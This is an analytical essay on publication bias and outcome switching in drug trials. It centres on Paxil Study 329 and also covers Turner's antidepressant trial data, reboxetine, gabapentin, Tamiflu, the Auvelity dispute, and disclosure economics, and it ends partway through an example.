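The 2001 article appeared in the *Journal of the American Academy of Child and Adolescent Psychiatry*, with Martin Keller of Brown University as first author. It gave results for the two primary outcomes and also for four outcomes that were not in the protocol. Paroxetine beat placebo on those four and on nothing else:

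| Outcome | In the protocol? | P value, paroxetine v placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in total Hamilton score | Yes, primary | 0.13 |
| Response | Yes, primary | 0.11 |
| Depression item of the Hamilton scale | No | 0.003 |
| Depression item of a diagnostic interview | No | 0.049 |
| Clinician rated patient "much" or "very much" improved | No | 0.020 |
| Remission | No | 0.019 |

The first two P values come from *Response from the authors of the original Study 329* (2016), in which ten of the original authors, including Keller and Birmaher, reply to the reanalysis. The other four come from a GSK summary that the psychiatrist David Healy, one of the reanalysts, quotes in *You Say Retractable, We Say Intractable* (2026).

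The protocol also required statisticians to compare all three groups at once first, and to compare paroxetine directly with placebo only if that overall test was significant. The company's report and the article both went straight to the direct comparisons. Le Noury and colleagues acknowledge that statisticians disagree about whether the overall test is always necessary, so this departure alone would not discredit the article.

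A bigger problem is that the analysis did not correct for the number of outcomes. The company's report made 112 comparisons, testing each drug against placebo on 28 measures in two versions of the dataset. If neither drug had any effect, five or six of these comparisons would be expected to cross the 5% threshold by chance, about half of them in a drug's favour. A simple correction is to divide the threshold by the number of measures. For the eight measures in the article, this lowers the threshold to 0.006, and only the depression item of the Hamilton scale is significant. For all 28, the threshold is 0.0018, and no result is significant.

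George Murgatroyd, a lawyer who represented about a dozen families in cases over Paxil, quotes a sentence from the Study 329 paper in his *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2025). The sentence lists "response (i.e. primary outcome measure)" among four measures on which paroxetine did significantly better than placebo. But the paper's own table gave response a P value of 0.11, which is not statistically significant. The paper seems to have used the primary outcome's name for remission, one of the added measures. The abstract concluded that paroxetine was "generally well tolerated and effective for major depression in adolescents", without mentioning that it had failed on the primary outcome.

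If the researchers added the four extra outcomes to the analysis before anyone knew which patients had taken which drug, they could not have chosen them for their favourable results. The company's report refers to an analysis plan that staff drew up about two months before breaking the blind. Le Noury and colleagues repeatedly asked GSK for documents to confirm this and received none. They maintain that the company changed the secondary outcomes both before and after breaking the blind.

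Keller and colleagues say that the academics, not the sponsor, added the measures before the blind was broken. They say they did so because specialists had come to regard the Hamilton scale as a poor gauge of mood in young people. This may be true, but it does not explain why the best of the four results was an item from the Hamilton scale. The sponsor had also filed other protocol changes as formal amendments, but not these additions.

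The authors are right that a careful reader of the article could have found the two failed primary outcomes. They defend their conclusion by saying that most results favoured paroxetine and resembled those in adults. At most, that would have justified calling the results promising. Neal Ryan, the second author, later testified that the trial showed only a "signal" of efficacy that needed support from further trials. GSK had run two such trials by the time the article came out.

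### The 1998 memo and the other two trials

SmithKline Beecham's staff had privately been much more negative about the results. In a memo of October 1998 about Study 329 and a second trial, they called it "commercially unacceptable" to admit that the drug had not been shown to work, because doing so would damage paroxetine's image. They planned to manage the release of the data to "minimize any potential negative commercial impact". Murgatroyd quotes both passages in his complaint, which is one side's case, but the memo has been public since an FDA hearing in February 2004. The plaintiffs' law firm Wisner Baum quotes another internal statement from 1998, that Study 329 had not shown a significant difference from placebo on its primary measures.

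These documents are unusually direct evidence of motive, because internal papers seldom explicitly give a commercial reason for keeping quiet about a failed trial. The documents are weaker evidence about the academics. When Keller learned of the memo in 2004, he emailed GSK to ask why they had all judged the study positive in 2001 if the company had judged it negative in 1998. His question suggests that nobody had told him the company's view, although he had seen the same failed primary outcomes.

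The second trial, Study 377, also ended in 1998, and a third, Study 701, produced results in early 2001. Neither showed that paroxetine worked better than placebo in young people with depression. Study 329 was the first of the company's trials in depressed children to be published, according to *Sharing Individual Participant Data (IPD) within the Context of the Trial Reporting System*. So in July 2001 GSK had three failed trials, but doctors could read about only one, in an article that presented it as a success.

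GSK submitted all three trials to the FDA in 2002. That October the agency replied that none of them had shown efficacy. Healy says that GSK asked the FDA not to mention the negative trials on the drug's label, and that the FDA agreed. In June 2003, almost two years after the article came out, the FDA publicly recommended against giving Paxil to under-18s with depression. A senior GSK executive told a congressional committee in 2004 that the three trials as a group did not provide enough evidence that Paxil was more effective than placebo.

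### Who wrote the article

In spring 1998, the company hired Scientific Therapeutics Information to turn its study report into a journal article. Murgatroyd says that the firm's writer, Sally Laden, wrote the first draft and sent it to Keller and to James McCafferty, a company employee. By the third draft, Keller was telling her that the main authors had only minor changes. She and McCafferty then made most of the revisions the journal's reviewers asked for. *Of Sophists and Spin-Doctors* notes that the published article had 22 authors, two of them company employees, and thanked Laden for "editorial assistance".

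Murgatroyd adds that at least ten of the academic authors did not comment on the drafts. Retraction Watch's *Controversial Paxil “Study 329” earns expression of concern after critic sues publisher* (2025) reports that the authors deny the article was ghostwritten. GSK has said the article "accurately reflects the honestly-held views of the clinical investigator authors". Both sides may be partly right, since an academic can sincerely agree with a draft that someone else wrote.

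Who wrote the draft matters less than whether the academics could check it. According to Murgatroyd, Ryan testified that none of the psychiatrists had access to the raw data. The article stated that all the authors did. If Ryan was right, they had to trust the company's tables, including its labels for side effects.

### New York's suit and GSK's public register

In June 2004 New York's attorney general, Eliot Spitzer, sued GSK for consumer fraud. He alleged that the company had suppressed and misreported trial data, creating a false impression that Paxil was safe and effective for depressed children. GSK settled for $2.5 million and agreed to make its trial data publicly accessible. The payment was tiny for GSK, but the agreement to disclose data had lasting effects.

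GSK set up an online register of results from the trials it sponsored. Sugarman, Loree and colleagues used it to analyse what they called a complete set of the company's published and unpublished trials of paroxetine for anxiety and depression (*The Efficacy of Paroxetine and Placebo in Treating Anxiety and Depression*, 2014). GSK also posted the full report on Study 329 on its website, so anyone could compare the planned outcomes with those in the article.

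A register on a company's own website depends on the company to maintain it. Healy wrote in July 2026 that the reports on Study 329 appeared to have been removed from GSK's site. The reanalysts had placed copies of the reports in an independent public repository in 2015. Healy also found that GSK still said on its French site that the trial supported a benefit from paroxetine in adolescents, while acknowledging that the primary outcomes were not significant and that the support came mainly from secondary measures.

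### The 2015 reanalysis

The reanalysis came out of an initiative called Restoring Invisible and Abandoned Trials (RIAT), which Peter Doshi of the *BMJ* and other researchers launched in 2013. They ask sponsors to publish missing trials and correct misleading articles. If a sponsor does not, independent researchers can publish their own account from the available records. GSK was asked about Study 329 in June 2013 and gave no sign that it would publish a correction.

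Le Noury and colleagues began with the study report on GSK's website. They also obtained data on individual patients and, after lengthy negotiation, about 77,000 pages of case report forms. GSK provided the forms only through a remote computer system that showed one page at a time and did not allow printing. The team needed about a thousand hours to read the forms of 93 patients, roughly a third of the total. At least 1,000 pages were missing from those forms, with no obvious pattern.

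The study report was enough to reanalyse the depression scores. The team found no discrepancies between its figures and the company's, so there is no sign that anyone falsified the scores. The article's claim that the drug worked depended on the choice of which outcomes to emphasise.

The case report forms mattered more for side effects. In the 93 sets of forms, the team found 23 adverse events on paroxetine and 10 on placebo that were missing from the company's listing. These were 14% of the paroxetine events and 13% of the placebo events, which looks more like careless transcription than a deliberate attempt to protect the drug. But more than half of the missing paroxetine events were psychiatric.

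The reanalysts counted 481 adverse events on paroxetine, compared with 338 in the company's report and 265 in the article. On placebo the figures were 330, 277 and 207. Much of the gap comes from different counting rules. The article left out any type of event that affected 5% of patients or fewer, whereas the reanalysts included all events, including those that occurred while patients were tapering off the drug. The difference in severity is harder to explain this way. Investigators had rated 32 psychiatric events as severe on paroxetine, compared with four on imipramine and six on placebo.

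### Suicidal behaviour as "emotional lability"

SmithKline Beecham used its own dictionary to code the investigators' descriptions of side effects. It coded most suicidal thoughts and acts as "emotional lability", which normally means rapid changes of mood. The reanalysts used MedDRA, an international dictionary that the FDA and GSK have since adopted. It has separate terms for suicidal thoughts and for self-harm or attempted suicide.

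The article then grouped psychiatric events under "nervous system" with headaches and dizziness, which were common in all three groups. It reported 115 nervous system events on paroxetine and 65 on placebo, a ratio of less than two to one. Without the headaches and dizziness, there were 61 events on paroxetine and 15 on placebo, a ratio of about four to one.

The article also reported serious adverse events in 11 patients on paroxetine and two on placebo, but said the treating investigators had linked only one of the 11 to the drug. Such judgements were not very reliable. One investigator, who knew that a patient was on placebo, described the patient's suicidal state as "definitely related" to the treatment because the placebo had not worked.

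The number of patients with suicidal or self-injuring behaviour depends on who did the counting:

| Source | Paroxetine (93 patients) | Imipramine (95) | Placebo (87) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 article | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Company's study report | 7 | 3 | 1 |
| 2015 reanalysis, including the taper period | 11 | 4 | 2 |

The relative risk hardly changes between the first row and the last. On the article's figures, the risk on paroxetine was 4.7 times that on placebo, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.6 to 39. On the reanalysts' figures it was 5.1 times, with an interval from 1.2 to 23. Only the second interval excludes 1, so a handful of extra cases makes the result statistically significant. The article's figures already contained a roughly fivefold difference, but most readers could not have noticed it because the article did not label the events as suicidal behaviour.

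Classifying those extra cases involved some judgement. Le Noury and colleagues say that other researchers could reasonably assign events from the taper period differently, and they identify three patients whose classification is open to question. They did not test the harms for statistical significance because they knew of no valid way to interpret such tests. In 2003 FDA reviewer Andrew Mosholder found a significant excess of suicidal events on paroxetine in Study 329. A later FDA analysis gave a confidence interval of 0.42 to 33.21 for the trial's risk ratio, which includes 1 and so is consistent with no added risk, but across all the SSRI trials it examined in young people, the drugs roughly doubled the risk. In 2004 the FDA ordered a prominent warning on the labels of all SSRIs.

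### The original authors' reply

Keller and colleagues objected to how the reanalysts had handled the side effects. The 93 patients whose forms they read were not a random sample, since 85 had dropped out and the other eight were already known to have become suicidal. Only one of the two people reading the forms had training in MedDRA. The reanalysts also worked from paper, whereas the original investigators had interviewed the patients face to face. These are fair points, but the selection matters less for the suicide counts, because those came from the company's study report, which covered all 275 patients.

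Le Noury and colleagues say they coded the events without knowing which treatment each patient had taken, but Keller and colleagues say the two reviewers did know.

The original authors also point out that MedDRA was not available when they ran the trial. That excuses their choice of dictionary, but they could still have reported suicide attempts as suicide attempts, because the investigators' own descriptions were available.

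The original authors' charge that the reanalysts were biased has some basis. Healy has been an expert witness for people suing GSK over paroxetine. Baum Hedlund, the law firm where Murgatroyd had worked, paid another reanalyst, Jon Jureidini, to analyse company documents for a class action over Study 329. Jureidini told the *Chronicle of Higher Education*, "We can't protect ourselves completely from our own biases." The original authors also had interests at stake, including their reputations. Murgatroyd alleges that GSK paid three of the trial's investigators, directly or indirectly, to travel and promote Paxil as a treatment for adolescents.

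These conflicts make little difference to the question of whether the drug worked, because both sides accept that the trial failed on its primary outcomes. *Antidepressants in Children and Adolescents* later reported a pooled estimate of paroxetine's effect in young people that also included zero. The conflicts matter more for the harms, because the reanalysts had to make choices about individual patients. They published their coding so that others could check those choices. Nobody could check the article in this way for its first few years.

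### The $3 billion settlement

In July 2012 GSK agreed to pay $3 billion to resolve criminal and civil cases brought by the US Justice Department. The cases concerned several drugs, and Study 329 was one part of them.

GSK pleaded guilty to three criminal charges. Two were for misbranding Paxil and another antidepressant, Wellbutrin, which means selling them with false or inadequate labelling. The third was for failing to report safety data on the diabetes drug Avandia to the FDA. GSK agreed to pay $1 billion to resolve the criminal charges and $2 billion to settle civil claims. No court decided whether it was liable for the civil claims.

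Prosecutors cited the 2001 article in their account of how GSK had promoted Paxil for children. They alleged that the company had helped to prepare, publish and distribute a misleading article that "gave the false impression that the study's findings were primarily positive". They also said that the marketing team sent it to some 2,000 sales representatives in August 2001, with a memo calling Paxil "truly a REMARKABLE product". None of the three charges was for publishing the article. Murgatroyd's letter to the US National Library of Medicine, *Formal Request for MEDLINE/PubMed Reevaluation* (2026), therefore overstates the outcome by describing it as a criminal conviction for misrepresenting a trial's findings. In 2013, the year after its plea, GSK wrote that it did not agree that the article was "false, fraudulent or misleading".

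### The dispute over retraction

The journal has never retracted the article. Murgatroyd lists formal requests for retraction in 2009, 2012, 2013, 2015 and 2023. Jureidini and his frequent co-author Leemon McHenry found 153 articles by 2008 that referred to the trial's efficacy results, and judged that 68 of them repeated false claims.

In August 2025 Murgatroyd sued the journal's owner, the American Academy of Child and Adolescent Psychiatry, and its publisher, Elsevier. He argued that selling the article broke the District of Columbia's consumer protection law, and asked the court to order a retraction. On 30 September the journal published an expression of concern, its first public warning about the article. The journal said a further review was under way. It did not say what the concerns were, who was conducting the review or when it would finish, as Doshi complained to Retraction Watch.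 Murgatroyd and Jureidini believe the lawsuit prompted the notice, which is plausible given the timing, but the academy would not discuss the details.

Judge Robert Okun dismissed the suit on 24 March 2026. The Superior Court of the District of Columbia's *Order* (2026) gives two reasons why Murgatroyd lacked standing, the legal right to bring the case. The first was that he had not shown that he bought the article to test or evaluate it, as the law required, since he seemed to want it for a book he was writing. The second was that an article about a drug, unlike the drug itself, was not a consumer good. The judge did not consider whether the article was misleading, and he dismissed the case without prejudice, so Murgatroyd can refile it.

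After the ruling, Murgatroyd was still waiting for the result of the journal's review, according to Retraction Watch's *Judge tosses lawsuit over controversial Paxil ‘Study 329’* (2026). In July 2026 Healy wrote that the journal had still not retracted the paper. He also reported that the court had refused the academy's attempt to recover more than $100,000 in legal fees from Murgatroyd, who was preparing another lawsuit. The review does not appear to have produced a public result by early December 2026.

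## Comparing regulators' files with published papers

The Vioxx and Study 329 files cannot show how often companies withhold results. To estimate that, researchers need a list of trials drawn up before anyone knew the results. They can look for each trial in the journals and count how many are missing or reported differently.

Ethics committees approve trials before they start, so they have lists of trials run by universities as well as companies. Their archives usually contain the protocol but not the results, while drug regulators have both. A company that wants the FDA to approve a drug must register every trial it intends to use in its application, with a protocol that fixes the methods in advance. It later submits the raw data, and FDA statisticians run their own analysis. *Effectiveness of antidepressants* points out that researchers using these files know about every such trial, whether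 or not a journal published it.

The FDA's list can also omit trials that a company never meant to use in seeking approval, and the agency generally publishes its reviews only for drugs it has approved.

In 1979, the psychologist Robert Rosenthal named the underlying worry the "file drawer problem" (Sparks, 2009, *Prying Open the File Drawer*). If 100 teams test a treatment that does nothing, about five will get a statistically significant result by chance. If journals print only those five, the evidence looks unanimous while the other 95 studies sit in file drawers. Rosenthal later helped measure how many antidepressant trials had gone unpublished.

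### Seventy-four antidepressant trials

Turner, Matthews and colleagues (2008), in *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*, studied 12 antidepressants that the FDA approved between 1987 and 2004. The agency's files contained 74 placebo-controlled trials of short-term treatment, with 12,564 patients in total. The team recorded whether the FDA had judged each trial positive or negative on its primary outcome. They classed a trial as questionable if it had failed on that outcome but done well on several secondary ones, or if it was inconclusive for other reasons.

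The team then searched databases and reference lists for a matching article. If they found none, they contacted the manufacturer and finally sent a certified letter with a deadline for reply. Few articles named a primary outcome, so the team used the comparison with placebo that each article reported first.

| FDA's verdict | Trials | Published in agreement with the FDA | Published as positive, against the FDA's verdict | Not published |
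|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Questionable | 12 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Negative | 24 | 3 | 5 | 16 |
| Total | 74 | 40 | 11 | 23 |

A doctor who read all 51 published trials would have seen 48 successes, or 94%. The FDA counted 38 successes in 74 trials, or 51%. Leaving out the 23 unpublished trials raises the success rate from 51% to 73% (37 of 51), and presenting 11 unsuccessful trials as successes raises it to 94%. Nine of those 11 articles omitted the disappointing primary result, and the other two gave it less prominence than a more favourable one.

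The unpublished trials were about as large as the published ones, with a median of 146 patients compared with 153. Size alone therefore does not explain why companies and investigators left them unpublished.

Turner and colleagues also compared effect sizes. An effect size here is the difference between drug and placebo divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much patients' scores vary. If the standard deviation is 8 points on a depression scale, an effect size of 0.5 means a 4-point advantage.

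| Trials | Source of the data | Average effect size |
|---|---|---|
| Unpublished | FDA | 0.15 |
| Published | FDA | 0.37 |
| All | FDA | 0.31 |
| Published | Journals | 0.41 |

The journals therefore overstated the benefit by about a third. With the same standard deviation, the drugs' advantage over placebo was 2.5 points in the FDA's data and 3.3 points in the journals. Missing trials account for slightly more than half the gap (0.31 to 0.37), and the way authors reported the published trials accounts for the rest (0.37 to 0.41).

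The inflation ranged from 11% for a slow-release form of paroxetine to 69% for nefazodone. The share of trials that went unpublished ranged from none for fluoxetine to 67% for bupropion, with sertraline at 60%, according to *Adjustment for reporting bias in network meta-analysis of antidepressant trials*. Fluoxetine's effect was still 14% larger in the journals, so publishing every trial did not prevent inflation.

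Each of the 12 drugs beat placebo when the team combined all its trials, so these results don't mean that antidepressants fail to work. A trial can easily miss a modest effect. If the true effect size is 0.31 and a trial divides 150 patients equally between drug and placebo, its chance of a significant result is slightly under 50%, close to the success rate in the FDA's files. Even if the journals' figure of 0.41 were right, only about 70% of such trials should have succeeded, so a statistically minded reader could have suspected from the journals alone that their 94% success rate was too high.

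The study probably overcounts unpublished trials somewhat, because the team ignored articles that covered several trials. It also looked only at the benefits of one class of drug. *Publication Bias in Antipsychotic Trials* applied the same method to 24 trials of antipsychotics and found less publication bias. Four trials were unpublished, and the journals' effect size was only slightly larger than the FDA's, a difference that could be due to chance. The 94% and 51% figures are therefore good evidence about antidepressants of that period but a poor guide to drugs in general.

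### Protocols against articles

An-Wen Chan and colleagues (2004), in *Empirical Evidence for Selective Reporting of Outcomes in Randomized Trials*, looked at trials of every kind. They identified 102 trials with published results from the protocols that ethics committees in Copenhagen and neighbouring Frederiksberg approved in 1994 and 1995. They compared 122 articles with the protocols, covering 3,736 outcomes.

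In 62% of the trials, the authors had changed, added or dropped at least one primary outcome. On average, a trial's articles gave too little detail about half of its benefit outcomes and 65% of its harm outcomes to include them in a meta-analysis. Authors were more likely to report a result fully if it was significant. For benefit outcomes, the odds of full reporting were 2.4 times as high for significant results as for non-significant ones. If authors fully reported 50% of their non-significant results, for example, they would fully report about 71% of their significant ones.

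Chan and colleagues also asked the trialists whether they had left out any outcomes. Of the 49 who answered, 42 said no, although the documents showed that they had. Some may have forgotten, since several years had passed. Either way, asking researchers what they left out is a poor substitute for reading the protocol.

Researchers need a regulator's file or a company's own reports to work out how the missing results would have changed doctors' advice to patients, because the ethics committees' files do not contain those results. Researchers have done this for several drugs.

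### Antidepressants for children

*Selective Serotonin Reuptake Inhibitors in Childhood Depression* (Craig Whittington and colleagues, 2004) combined the published trials of newer antidepressants in people aged 5 to 18. It then added unpublished trials from a review by the Committee on Safety of Medicines, which advised the British drug regulator.

Fluoxetine looked worthwhile with or without the unpublished data. For paroxetine and sertraline, the published trials suggested a weak or uncertain benefit, but the risks outweighed the benefits once the researchers added the unpublished trials. The only published paroxetine trial was Study 329. Unpublished trials of citalopram and venlafaxine were also unfavourable.

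By December 2003 the committee had already used these data to advise doctors against prescribing any of the five drugs except fluoxetine for depression in under-18s. A doctor relying on journals could reasonably have prescribed paroxetine or sertraline to a depressed teenager while the regulator's advisers held the evidence against doing so.

### Reboxetine

Once Pfizer had supplied most of its reports on reboxetine, IQWiG could compare the published evidence with nearly the full record. *Reboxetine for Acute Treatment of Major Depression* (Dirk Eyding and colleagues, 2010) analysed 13 trials with 4,098 patients. Data on 74% of those patients had never been published.

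Across all the data, patients on reboxetine were not significantly more likely to recover than patients on placebo, and more patients on reboxetine quit because of side effects. Patients on reboxetine were also less likely to recover than patients on SSRIs (odds ratio 0.80, confidence interval 0.67 to 0.96). The published trials had overstated reboxetine's benefit over placebo by up to 115%.

Germany's public health insurers stopped paying for reboxetine in 2011. British regulators reviewed the evidence that year and left the drug on the market, judging that its benefits still outweighed its risks. The FDA had never approved reboxetine, so a study like Turner's would have missed it. Some of the worst cases may be in files that the FDA does not publish.

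### Gabapentin

Most of the disputed gabapentin trials tested uses the FDA had not approved, so researchers had to rely on company documents from a lawsuit. *Outcome Reporting in Industry-Sponsored Trials of Gabapentin for Off-Label Use* (Swaroop Vedula and colleagues, 2009) compared the protocols and internal reports of 20 trials with what was published.

Twelve of the 20 trials had been published, and in eight of those 12 the published primary outcome differed from the one in the protocol. The 12 protocols had 21 primary outcomes between them. Six of these were missing from the articles, and four appeared there as secondary outcomes. The articles also included 12 primary outcomes that were not in the protocols.

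This mattered for patients with migraine, who were taking gabapentin partly because of published trials. Mattias Linde and colleagues (2013) included unpublished results in *Gabapentin or Pregabalin for the Prophylaxis of Episodic Migraine in Adults* and concluded that gabapentin does not prevent migraine attacks.

### Tamiflu

Governments stockpiled the influenza drug Tamiflu (oseltamivir) partly because they believed it prevented pneumonia and other complications. The British government alone spent £424 million on it. Cochrane, an international network of researchers who review medical evidence, had endorsed that belief in 2006. In 2009 a Japanese paediatrician, Keiji Hayashi, pointed out that Cochrane's conclusion relied on a pooled analysis of ten trials by the manufacturer, Roche, and that eight of the ten had never been published in full.

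The Cochrane team asked Roche for the trial reports and did not get the full set until 2013. By then the team had decided to ignore journal articles and use only full study reports and regulators' comments. Tom Jefferson and colleagues (2014) published the results in *Neuraminidase Inhibitors for Preventing and Treating Influenza in Healthy Adults and Children*. In 20 trials, Tamiflu shortened adults' symptoms by about 17 hours, from 7 days to 6.3. The team found no reduction in hospital admissions and no reliable evidence that Tamiflu prevented pneumonia, but did find more nausea and vomiting. In 2017 the World Health Organization moved Tamiflu off its core list of essential medicines.

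Other researchers read the data more favourably. In *Oseltamivir Treatment for Influenza in Adults* (2015), Joanna Dobson and colleagues, whose work Roche indirectly funded, reanalysed patients' records. Among patients with confirmed influenza, 0.6% of those on Tamiflu went into hospital, against 1.7% on placebo. Jefferson's team had counted everyone who entered the trials with flu-like symptoms, including people who turned out to have something else.

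Both choices are defensible. Doctors usually prescribe the drug before they know whether a patient has influenza, which is a reason to count everyone. A government preparing for a pandemic, when most people with symptoms would have influenza, might prefer Dobson's figures. But outsiders could debate this only after Roche released the reports, and by then governments had already bought the drug.

### The 2026 dispute over Auvelity

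There is a similar dispute over a newer antidepressant, Auvelity. It combines the cough medicine dextromethorphan with bupropion, an older antidepressant that slows the body's breakdown of dextromethorphan. The FDA approved it in August 2022. When the manufacturer, Axsome Therapeutics, announced the approval, it cited a placebo-controlled trial called GEMINI and a smaller trial called ASCEND, which compared Auvelity with bupropion alone.

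*Effect of AXS-05 (Dextromethorphan-Bupropion) in Major Depressive Disorder*, published in the *American Journal of Psychiatry*, presented the ASCEND trial as a clear success. In November 2026 the physician Kevin Kennedy wrote in *The FDA considered the key Auvelity trial negative* that the FDA had judged the trial negative. He says he spent more than 200 hours reading FDA documents, trial documents and legal filings, and that he has described the discrepancies in a letter to the same journal.

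The FDA had once been more favourable. In March 2019 it gave Auvelity a status meant to speed up the development of promising drugs, because of "positive topline results" from ASCEND, according to a memo in the FDA's *Other Review(s)* (2022). This does not contradict Kennedy, since topline results are an early summary and the company did not apply for approval until 2021. A memo from August 2021 in the same file mentions "outstanding clinical deficiencies" in the application but does not connect them to ASCEND.

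The article itself shows a weakness in the trial: investigators randomly assigned 97 patients, but the main analysis included only 80. An independent assessor, who did not know which treatment each patient was taking, reviewed the initial records and ruled out 17 patients, nearly all because their depression did not seem severe enough. Five were on Auvelity and 12 on bupropion. An imbalance this large would arise by chance about one time in nine, so it is not evidence of manipulation. But excluding patients after randomisation can make the groups less alike. Axsome Therapeutics also said in a press release that 80 patients had been randomised, which hid the exclusions.

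The trial was so small that excluding 17 patients could matter a lot. After six weeks, 20 of the 43 remaining patients on Auvelity (47%) had recovered, compared with 6 of the 37 on bupropion (16%). If all 12 excluded bupropion patients had also recovered, and none of the five on Auvelity had, the rates would be 42% on Auvelity and 37% on bupropion. This worst case for Auvelity is unlikely, although people with milder depression need to improve less to count as recovered.

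The article's main result also looks more precise than it should. Averaged over the six weeks, depression scores fell by 4.9 points more on Auvelity, with a 95% interval from 3.1 to 6.8. At week six alone, the difference was 5.2 points, with an interval from 1.1 to 9.3. Averaging five visits would narrow the interval this much only if a patient's scores at different visits were unrelated, but they are usually closely related. A more cautious calculation would probably still favour Auvelity among these 80 patients, but with a wider interval.

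The article's defence of the exclusions is reasonable. Clinics sometimes exaggerate patients' symptoms to get them into a trial, which can hide a real effect. The independent check was planned in advance, the assessor saw no results recorded after treatment began, and the article lists the uneven exclusions among its limitations.

Part of the trial's plan was confidential, which makes that defence harder for others to check. The clinics received a protocol that described ASCEND as mainly a safety study, but not the separate document that detailed the main analysis. This was meant to stop investigators' hopes from affecting their ratings. But anyone who compared that protocol with the article, the method Chan's team used in Denmark, would not have found the main analysis in the protocol.

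For patients, the dispute is mostly about whether Auvelity is better than bupropion alone, which is available as a cheap generic. GEMINI compared Auvelity with placebo, so it did not test this. If the FDA's reviewers did judge ASCEND negative, doctors have much less reason to choose Auvelity over bupropion.

### Honest disagreement about analysis

Companies can object that the FDA's reading of a trial is not the only reasonable one. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that the methods agreed with the FDA are not necessarily the best. They argue for using these methods because the company and the agency chose them before seeing the results, which guards against outcome switching.

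The objection is strongest for the 12 questionable trials, which had some good results. But even if the FDA had called all 12 positive, only 68% of trials would have counted as positive, still far below the 94% in the journals. Only three of the 24 trials that the FDA judged plainly negative were published as negative. An honest disagreement would also normally be visible in the article, which might report the planned result alongside the one the authors preferred. Nine of the 11 conflicting articles gave readers no such information.

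### Do journals or sponsors keep trials out of print?

Turner and colleagues could not tell whether companies and authors had failed to submit the missing trials or journals had rejected them. The surveys and the *JAMA* study described earlier suggest that authors are mainly responsible, since most unpublished studies were never submitted to a journal. But the surveys rely on researchers' accounts of their own behaviour, and editors may treat a manuscript differently when they know they are being studied.

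*Testing for the Presence of Positive-Outcome Bias in Peer Review* (Gwendolyn Emerson and colleagues, 2010) gives better evidence of bias at the journals. Reviewers at two orthopaedic journals each received one of two nearly identical versions of an invented manuscript, one reporting a positive result and the other no difference. About 97% of those who received the positive version recommended publishing it, compared with 80% of those who received the other.

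Reviewers do prefer positive results, but a preference of this size cannot explain the antidepressant figures. If the companies had submitted all 36 unsuccessful trials and journals had accepted 80%, about 29 would have appeared, but only 14 did. A sponsor could also have sent a rejected article to another journal. The experiment covered only two journals, and editors can overrule reviewers, but the bias would have to be several times larger to account for the gap.

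Journals' decisions explain even less in the other cases. No editor stopped Pfizer from giving its reboxetine trials to IQWiG, or Roche from giving its reports to Cochrane. Editors may reward authors who switch outcomes, but the authors decide what to put in the manuscript. Sponsors and authors therefore seem to bear most of the responsibility, while journals make the problem somewhat worse.

### Trials without a commercial sponsor

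Researchers with nothing to sell also publish selectively. The Stanley Medical Research Institute, a non-profit organisation, funded 238 psychiatric trials whose fate *From case-control averages to validated subgroups* summarises. Its figures can be set beside Turner's:

| Trials | Positive trials published | Other trials published |
|---|---|---|
| Company trials of antidepressants | 97% (37 of 38) | 39% (14 of 36) |
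| Trials funded by the Stanley institute | 86% (of 86) | 53% (of 152) |

Positive company trials were about 2.5 times as likely to be published as unsuccessful ones. For the non-profit's trials, the ratio was 1.6. The two samples differ in their treatments and in what counts as positive, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of commercial funding. It also leaves out outcome switching, which occurred in 11 of the 14 unsuccessful company trials that were published.

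Outcome switching is common in publicly funded research too. Chan and colleagues repeated their Danish study on 48 trials funded by the Canadian government's health research agency, in *Outcome Reporting Bias in Randomized Trials Funded by the Canadian Institutes of Health Research* (2004). The primary outcomes in the article differed from those in the protocol in 40% of the trials. A disclosure rule that applied only to companies would not cover these trials, although companies' unpublished trials are more likely to concern a drug patients are already taking.

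## Why sponsors stay silent, and what disclosure rules can change

Trials go unpublished more often because of sponsors and authors than because of journals. Yet a company should gain little by hiding a bad result if doctors know it has tested the drug, because they should assume the worst when it publishes nothing. Economists have worked out when buyers can draw this conclusion, and how disclosure rules affect a company's decision to run a trial at all.

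### Why silence should count against a seller

The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published the basic result in 1981. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) explains it with a box of apples. Buyers can see that the box holds between 0 and 100 apples, and they know the seller has counted them. The seller may keep quiet but may not lie. A seller with three apples would get a better price by announcing "at least three", so a seller who says nothing must have an empty box. Similarly, "at least six" must mean exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said seven. Buyers always assume the worst that fits the seller's words, so the seller does best by giving the true number.

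The same reasoning applies to drugs. Suppose there are three equally common grades of drug, worth $90, $60 and $30 per patient to a hospital that knows which is which. A hospital that does not know will pay the average value of the drugs whose makers have stayed silent:

| Makers who stay silent | What the hospital pays for a silent maker's drug | Who gains by disclosing |
|---|---|---|
| All three | $60 | The maker of the $90 drug |
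| Makers of the $60 and $30 drugs | $45 | The maker of the $60 drug |
| Maker of the $30 drug | $30 | Nobody |

Once the best maker discloses, the hospital expects less of the drugs whose makers stay silent, so the middle maker has a reason to disclose too. Economists call this unravelling. The hospital ends up knowing the grade of every drug, although no law required anyone to reveal it.

Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, also concluded that a salesman who can conceal any of several pieces of data, but cannot misreport them, will disclose them all, because the buyer assumes that anything missing is unfavourable. Milgrom noted that this makes an extreme assumption about what buyers can check, in effect that they can verify the statement "I have reported everything I know."

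Grossman concluded that if disclosure costs nothing, the government has no need to encourage it beyond banning lies. He told readers to treat this conclusion with "extreme caution" because it fails when disclosure is costly. In medicine, most doctors had no idea that trial results were missing. That explains much of what happened better than cost does, since posting a summary is cheap compared with running a trial. Pfizer withheld most of its reboxetine data, yet German health insurers went on paying for the drug.

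### When buyers cannot tell whether a result exists

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information, such as earnings forecasts, whose release would move the share price without changing the company's future earnings. One of his answers was that outsiders may not know whether the managers have any information, so a company that withholds bad news can be mistaken for one that has no news.

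Suppose that half of all new drugs are good, that sponsors run a trial of 60% of them, and that a trial always reveals whether the drug is good. Sponsors publish only the good results. Out of 100 drugs:

| | Good drugs | Bad drugs |
|---|---|---|
| Sponsor ran a trial | 30, all published | 30, all hidden |
| Sponsor ran no trial | 20 | 20 |

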